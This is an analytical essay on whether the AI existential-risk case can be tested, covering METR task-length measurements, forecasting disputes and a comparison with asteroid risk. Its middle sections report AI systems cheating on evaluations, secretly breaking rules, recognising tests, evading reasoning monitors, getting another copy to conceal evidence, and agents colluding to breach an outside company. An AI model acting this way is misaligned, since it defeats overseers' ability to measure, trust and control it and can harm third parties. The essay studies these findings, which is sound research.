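Many proponents of the AI risk case claim only a serious probability that each of its premises is true. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Most people who worry about such risks expect them in years, not months. Six months without either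 event would not prove his estimate wrong, just as a century without an asteroid impact reveals little about the impact rate.

So researchers again have to test auxiliary claims. They have now measured what AI systems can do, how they behave in tests, and what some have done without permission.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a person. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

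METR pays specialists to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which the chance is one half. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model should complete a half-hour task 80% of the time.

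A model with a two-hour horizon may complete some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on an earlier set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

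In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
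| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR (2026) later reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

In the January data, the best models' horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by 3.6, 6.9 and 17, so a forecast depends heavily on the year in which the trend line starts.

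Kwa and colleagues published their trend in March 2025, before several of these models existed, so it was a prediction of sorts. They had found a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes would grow to about 146 minutes nine months later, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The measured value was 320 minutes, or about 260 after subtracting the full 20%. Growth continued exponentially, as they had predicted, but faster than their main estimate. They had also warned that growth might have sped up since 2024.

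This result bears on the first premise because a scientific barrier should eventually cause a slowdown, and METR has not seen one. But Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, so a few years of rapid growth can't rule out a later barrier. The forecast also comes from fitting a line to past models, so someone who rejects the AI risk case could have made it too.

### Why the June 2026 values were not robust

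In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

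| Treatment of cheating | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 | Beyond the reliable range |

None of these choices is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding loopholes. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

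It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That was a reasonable judgement about one model, but it can't be used to test the trend because it partly relied on it.

Cheating worsened an existing weakness, which was the shortage of long tasks with measured human times. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

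Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found another problem with the scale. Tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress.

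*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks in the new set that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

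The models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

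### Performance on real work

Developers have begun to publish how well their models do on real tasks that staff assign. In November OpenAI reported that its agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved, so part of the rise could come from the choice of tasks.

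The agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of a couple of hours, compared with tasks of about a week in METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates an even larger gap at 80% success. It puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and says projections from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

Some of that gap exists because METR's human times are those of a competent newcomer. Naam accepts that an expert already familiar with the work might need only a tenth as long, which would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. His objection still matters for the first premise, because the argument that AI will soon improve itself is about real research, where goals are vague and nobody can score the result automatically.

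### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cappelen and colleagues' first reason to doubt a scientific barrier is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of this. They found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on its capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

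METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, but called that share very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also notes that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

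Outsiders can't check the most important steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The change appears smaller in OpenAI's published figures. The best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of a similar index, compared with 14 a year in an outside estimate that goes back to late 2024. That is 17% faster, though the periods overlap and the methods may differ.

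Forecasters had predicted that AI would speed up AI research, but they disagreed about how much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz puts the measured acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Naam finds that the same scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. How well the scenario has done therefore depends on which of its claims is checked, and Anthropic has withheld some of the evidence for the claim about speed.

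### Do models behave differently in tests?

The second premise is about what extremely powerful systems would do. Nobody has such a system to test, so researchers look for early signs in current models, such as deceiving the people who supervise them.

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They put OpenAI's model o3 in situations where it could gain by secretly breaking a rule, and it secretly broke the rule in 13% of cases. They then trained it to reason about written principles against deception before acting. When they tested it in 26 kinds of situation that differed from its training, the rate had fallen to 0.4%.

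The model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied how strongly the reasoning treated the situation as a test, more awareness led to fewer covert actions. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from the model recognising tests, in which case it would take covert actions more often when nothing suggested a test.

Another experiment from 2025 measured how well models can tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked models to judge which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

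Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

That looks like a large improvement, but zero is hard to interpret. A model that overstepped 3% of the time would still get through 100 attempts without a lapse about one time in twenty. GPT-6 Astra may also have recognised the test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz describes it as already highly aware of evaluations, and quotes OpenAI's finding that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, the successor was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This weakens the hope that people could detect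 and disable dangerous systems.

Such results make the second premise hard to test. Misbehaviour suggests that a model's goals are hard to control, but good behaviour may mean that the model has learned to hide them. Unless researchers can distinguish honesty from concealment, they can count either result in favour of the premise, so neither result tests it.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol says that the model cheated and, in incidents that OpenAI disclosed, tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI caught this, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer such lapses. Fewer lapses could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better. According to METR, outsiders can't determine which by testing a model just before release,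 because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Researchers might be able to do so if they can examine a model's internal workings or observe it when it has no reason to suspect a test.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted the general pattern in *Superintelligence* (2014), warning that an AI system with bad goals might behave well while it was weak and under observation. He did not estimate how often this would happen, and he was describing a system with a long-term plan. A simpler explanation also fits the experiments: models learn from text about AI tests, and developers reward them for doing well in tests. The results support the claim that good behaviour in a test is unreliable evidence, but we can learn much less from them about whether these systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity.

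### What agents have done without permission

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

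The agents were communicating, so one agent's decisions could influence hundreds of others. The whole episode is therefore closer to one observation than to 1,200, and it does not show that 58% of agents misbehave.

The breach is evidence for the second premise because it shows that agents can harm outsiders while pursuing a goal nobody intended, and that a developer's controls can fail to stop them. It doesn't show that agents would seek to destroy anyone. The breach is also relevant to the first premise, because Cappelen and colleagues think large numbers of systems working together could be dangerous even if none of them is superhuman.

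*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, had described the underlying problem as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The paper anticipated the kind of failure but not its scale or frequency.

Repeated tests can supply a rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. For a sample this small, a standard way to calculate the 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

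(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.082, *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval is 9.5% ± 5.0%, or about 4.5% to 14%. The calculation assumes that the runs were independent. If many of them repeated a few scenarios, the true uncertainty is larger.

The interval accounts for chance, but not for differences between a test and ordinary use. Testers look for failures, so they tend to choose tasks in which a model is more likely to overstep, and they may switch off safeguards that the public version has. Both would make the test rate higher than the ordinary rate. If the model detects the test and behaves better, the test rate would be lower. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so the ordinary rate could lie well outside the interval in either direction.

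A much lower rate could still matter. If agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and overstepped in one of every million, there would be 100 incidents a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below even one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 ordinary tasks without an incident. Developers could collect that many from the records of their own agents, if their monitors reliably caught incidents.

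## Does AI risk have the conditions that the asteroid case had?

Even if developers measured exactly how often their agents overstep, they would still need a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from that rate. Seven conditions helped researchers make a similar estimate for asteroids, but AI risk does not fully meet any of them.

| Condition in the asteroid case | Does AI risk meet it? | Reason |
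|---|---|---|
| Small events obey the same laws as large ones | Not as far as anyone knows | No established law links incidents to catastrophes |
| Harmless objects carry information about harmful ones | In part | Current models have some of the feared faults, but later models may differ |
| Past events left an archive | No | There has been no AI catastrophe, and the analogies disagree |
| What people say doesn't move the hazard | No | Developers and governments react to warnings |
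| Instruments and theory already existed | In part | Researchers have tests, but no theory of how a much stronger model will behave |
| A safe test was available | In part | Experiments are cheap, but only on models that exist |
| A public body set a numerical target | No | Nobody can estimate what share of the dangers testers have found |

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, so a forecaster must be able to justify any probability that influences policy. They know of only three ways to do this. An inductive estimate comes from a reference class, the set of past cases most like the new one, as when an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the event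 would come about. A subjective estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, which others may trust if the forecaster has a good record.

Some researchers treat asteroids as an exception among existential risks because both induction and deduction can be used to study them. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, so researchers can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how much energy an impact would need to darken the sky and ruin harvests. This works because an impact is a purely physical process.

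People have suggested reference classes for AI risk, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The available models are no more useful for this. Some assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is doubtful, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

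In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. They ranged from recalled cars to species that died out after humans arrived. His estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes.

One of his classes, past inventions that people might have feared would end humanity, shows why the range is so wide. If *n* such inventions have appeared and humanity has survived them all, a standard statistical assumption gives the next one a 1/(2*n* + 2) probability of ending humanity. Counting about ten categories of invention gives 4.5%, while counting some 90 separate inventions gives about 0.5%. The history of technology doesn't show which count is right. AI therefore has many possible reference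 classes but no agreed way to choose among them.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the asteroid case look simpler than it was. Extrapolating from small impacts would have misled astronomers badly. If they had started from one 10-metre impact every 40 years and extended the steep size distribution found below 90 metres up to a kilometre, they would have expected a kilometre-wide asteroid to hit about once every 15 million years. The current estimate is once every 640,000 years. The rate became reliable because astronomers found nearly all the large asteroids. The threshold for a global catastrophe still depends heavily on assumptions. The contrast between asteroids and AI is therefore strong for the impact rate, but much weaker for the claim that civilisation would collapse.

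### What the forecasters say

Without a reference class or a theory, only subjective estimates remain. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions, tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
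|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper quartile is 48 times their lower quartile. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25%. This doesn't show that estimates have risen, because their question also covered permanent disempowerment and people who doubt the risk are unlikely to attend such a meeting.

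Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which forecasters to believe, because scoring rules barely penalise anyone who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

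That result depends on the mix of questions. A tester who suspected exaggeration would ask only about rare events. If a forecaster correctly gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. The tester could therefore detect exaggeration with a few hundred well-chosen questions. But Narayanan and Kapoor can still object that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

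Molly Hickman, a forecaster who worked on a follow-up to the tournament, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret differently. They also expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

Hickman thinks much of the value of a probability comes from watching it change. She imagines someone who puts the risk at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid. When the attack happens, this person raises the risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. The mistake still supports her case, because nobody could have found it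 if she had written "very unlikely" instead of giving numbers.

How accurate a probability has to be also depends on its use. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that cost-benefit analysis needs an accurate probability, but ranking two dangers only requires knowing which is more likely. The experts' estimates vary too much for cost-benefit analysis. They might be good enough to rank AI risk against asteroids, since even 0.25% is thousands of times the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting in a given century. But that ranking assumes the estimates are at least somewhat informative, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

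Hickman also argues that numbers let people hold forecasters to account. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 tournament questions to come due. Four concerned AI benchmarks, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes on these four questions a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. But accuracy across all 38 questions did not correlate with forecasters' views on long-term risk. The tournament has so far let people hold forecasters to account for their predictions of AI progress, but it has done little to show whose estimate of extinction risk is better.

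### Can data without a catastrophe settle anything?

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not settle on a probability of AI catastrophe. The argument uses Bayes's rule for comparing two views:

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | doomed view) / P(data | safe view)

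Suppose someone thinks AI is four times as likely to turn out safe as to destroy humanity. In either case there would have been no catastrophe yet, so the absence of one leaves the odds at four to one. With an asteroid, each new observation fits some orbits better than others, so astronomers who start with different opinions end up with nearly the same probability of impact.

New evidence can even widen disagreement. If a model discovers many security flaws, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than people can control them, while another may expect the news to prompt governments to act. METR's comment that it might worry more if later models showed fewer lapses shows how hard it can be to agree on what a result means.

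The argument fails if the rival views differ on how likely intermediate events are. Suppose the chance each year that an AI system will acquire large resources without permission is 30% on the doomed view and 10% on the safe view. A year without such an event multiplies the odds of doom by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so ten such years would cut the odds to about a twelfth. A year with such an event would triple the odds.

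A long enough period without a catastrophe would also be evidence about the risk. The essay claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's initial opinions unchanged. But if the risk were a constant 0.3% a year, or about 20% by 2100, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years would be only 5%. After such a period, someone could maintain the original view only by repeatedly postponing the predicted danger, which Lakatos would have called a degenerating research programme.

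The essay accepts the exception for intermediate events. It recommends that rival camps agree beforehand on an event that would have to precede a catastrophe, and on how that event should change their estimates. One suggested event is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for such events. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics were asked to find the questions, mostly answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds the most. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

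One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Both groups said the answer would affect their views. But answering one of the top questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. That figure is an average over possible answers, so a surprising answer could close more. The two groups also tended to care about different questions. The LessWrong argument is therefore wrong in principle, but it is close to right in practice for evidence that may arrive by 2030.

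These people answered before the incidents of 2026, and some may have changed their minds since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that answered the same question about AI's effect on society in 2025 and again in 2026, which makes such changes easier to track.

The essay also argues that no finite record can show that humanity has lost its potential permanently, because it might recover later. This is true, but it is equally true of a civilisation ruined by an asteroid.

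### A hazard that people are building

Asteroids exist independently of human activity, so astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if people do nothing. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no such baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI. A baseline in which AI becomes more capable while nobody makes it safer would be unrealistic, because companies want products that follow instructions and so work on control anyway.

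Warnings can also change the probability they describe. Rowe and Beard observe that if people overestimate a danger they may work harder to prevent it, and so make it less likely. A warning could instead increase the danger, for instance by convincing a government that it must build a powerful system before a rival does. If a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, it may be impossible to tell whether the forecast was wrong or people acted on it in time.

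AI models also change much faster than asteroids. An asteroid catalogue stays useful for decades, but developers replace their models within months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's November results suggest, it grows tenfold in a year. Researchers can reuse their methods on the new models, but they have to repeat the measurements. The new models may also be better at recognising tests, a problem that did not arise when DART tested deflection on Dimorphos.

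On the other hand, people can change an AI system's design or decide not to build it, while astronomers can only try to deflect the asteroids that exist.

### Cheap experiments

AI researchers have a large advantage over astronomers because they can easily repeat and vary their experiments. NASA has tested asteroid deflection only once. AI researchers can run a model on the same task hundreds of times, then change one sentence in the task and run it again. They can also deliberately give a model a hidden fault and see whether their tests detect it. With equivalent experiments, astronomers would by now have measured the momentum enhancement factor for many kinds of asteroid.

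Researchers can experiment only on existing models, while warnings about AI risk concern more powerful ones. Thirty thousand runs would give a precise error rate for a current model but would not show whether its successor will behave the same way. Engineers faced a similar gap between Dimorphos and a kilometre-wide asteroid, but they could use mechanics to calculate the effect of the extra mass. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a much stronger model's behaviour from a current model's. They lack a theory more than they lack data, and cheap experiments may be the best way to find one.

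### A Torino scale for AI

Some researchers have tried to borrow tools from the asteroid programme for AI. On the blogging site Science 2.0, the physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed an AI danger scale modelled on the Torino scale. He sorts threats by likelihood, from below 1 in 10,000 to above 50%, and by three levels of severity, then gives each a score from 0 to 10. An existential threat scores 10 if its probability is above 1 in 10,000, and 9 if it is lower.

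By this rule, estimates of 0.38% and 12% both score 10, and a one-in-a-billion threat still scores 9. So the scale hides most of the disagreement, and new evidence can hardly change the score. New observations can change a Torino rating a great deal, as they did for Apophis.

Dorigo admits that his values are arbitrary and shouldn't guide the allocation of resources. He wants to start a discussion, and the scale may be good enough for that. But the Torino scale communicated probabilities that astronomers could already calculate, and a scale for AI would not be based on any such calculation. An AI scale would be more useful for things that researchers can measure, such as how often an agent takes unsanctioned actions and how much harm those actions do.

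A regulator could also set a target for such a measure, for example fewer than one unsanctioned action in 10,000 tasks, and outsiders could check whether developers met it. Meeting this target would be less informative than meeting the 90% goal for asteroids, because astronomers could estimate how many objects they had missed, while nobody knows how many kinds of dangerous behaviour testers have missed. A developer might also meet the target by training its models to do well only on the test.

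### From small incidents to large ones

A more ambitious approach would be to find a law relating the frequency of small AI incidents to that of large ones. The simplest candidate is a power law, in which the number of incidents a year that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*a*). Suppose, for illustration, that 100 incidents a year each kill at least one person. An incident that kills all 8 billion people would then happen on average once in 80 million years if *a* is 1, but about once in 900 years if *a* is 0.5.

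Freitas-Groff tried such a calculation, combining the frequency of critical AI incidents with the chance, under various distributions, that one would kill 8 billion people. His highest result was about 0.1% over fifty years, and he called the method a "tenuous and poor fit".

More incidents would make the estimate of the exponent more precise, since its standard error is roughly *a* divided by the square root of the number of incidents. If *a* is 0.7 and there are 100 incidents, the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.84, and the estimated rate of extinction varies across it by a factor of about 500. With 10,000 incidents, the rate varies by less than a factor of two.

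However, this calculation assumes that one law holds from one death to eight billion. Even asteroids don't follow a single power law between 10 metres and a kilometre. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published by From the New World, objects to the idea that a small disaster implies at least a 1% or 5% chance of one orders of magnitude larger. The objection is fair, but extrapolation could also make the danger look too small. If a system with harmful aims behaved well until it could act decisively, small incidents would give little warning of the catastrophe.

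To establish a law, researchers would first need a complete record of incidents above a stated level of harm. They would also need to know how many tasks agents had carried out, because otherwise they could mistake an increase in use for an increase in danger. They could then fit the exponent to small incidents and publish a forecast of how many incidents would be ten or a hundred times as harmful. If such forecasts came true for several developers and generations of models, they would be confirmed novel predictions in Lakatos's sense.

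Researchers would also need evidence that the same process causes small and large harms. Developers fix faults after an incident, so the exponent might not stay constant. Even a well-confirmed law could be trusted only somewhat beyond the largest recorded incident, and every AI incident so far has fallen far short of extinction.

### Do shifting definitions of AGI show degeneration?

Some critics argue that AGI research is already degenerating, in Lakatos's sense, because the meaning of AGI keeps changing. By their account, AGI meant human-level ability across mental tasks before 2020, and the benchmark was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. When chatbots passed informal versions of the test but reasoned badly, researchers decided the test had never been enough. OpenAI then defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable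 work, and in 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that AGI had already arrived. The critics think the later definitions accommodated failures without predicting anything new.

The chronology is partly wrong, since OpenAI's definition appeared in its 2018 charter, before the chatbots. The critics also said that agents working reliably for long periods on genuinely new tasks would count as a recovery. METR's finding that models can complete some week-long tasks partly meets that criterion.

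The charge is stronger against forecasts of when AGI will arrive. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that figure but think it means little, because the question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. When astronomers changed the brightness limit for a kilometre-wide asteroid, they could calculate how this affected the count. Nobody knows how to convert a forecast about exams into a forecast of when AI could do most economically valuable work.

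The case for AI existential risk can be made without relying on the term "AGI". Cappelen and colleagues define the systems they worry about by whether they could threaten humanity's survival, so a looser definition of AGI leaves their argument unchanged. The risk case would be degenerating if its adherents kept moving the expected date of catastrophe while predicting nothing new. To test this, critics need dated predictions that could fail, and the claim that powerful AI would destroy humanity has so far produced few of them.
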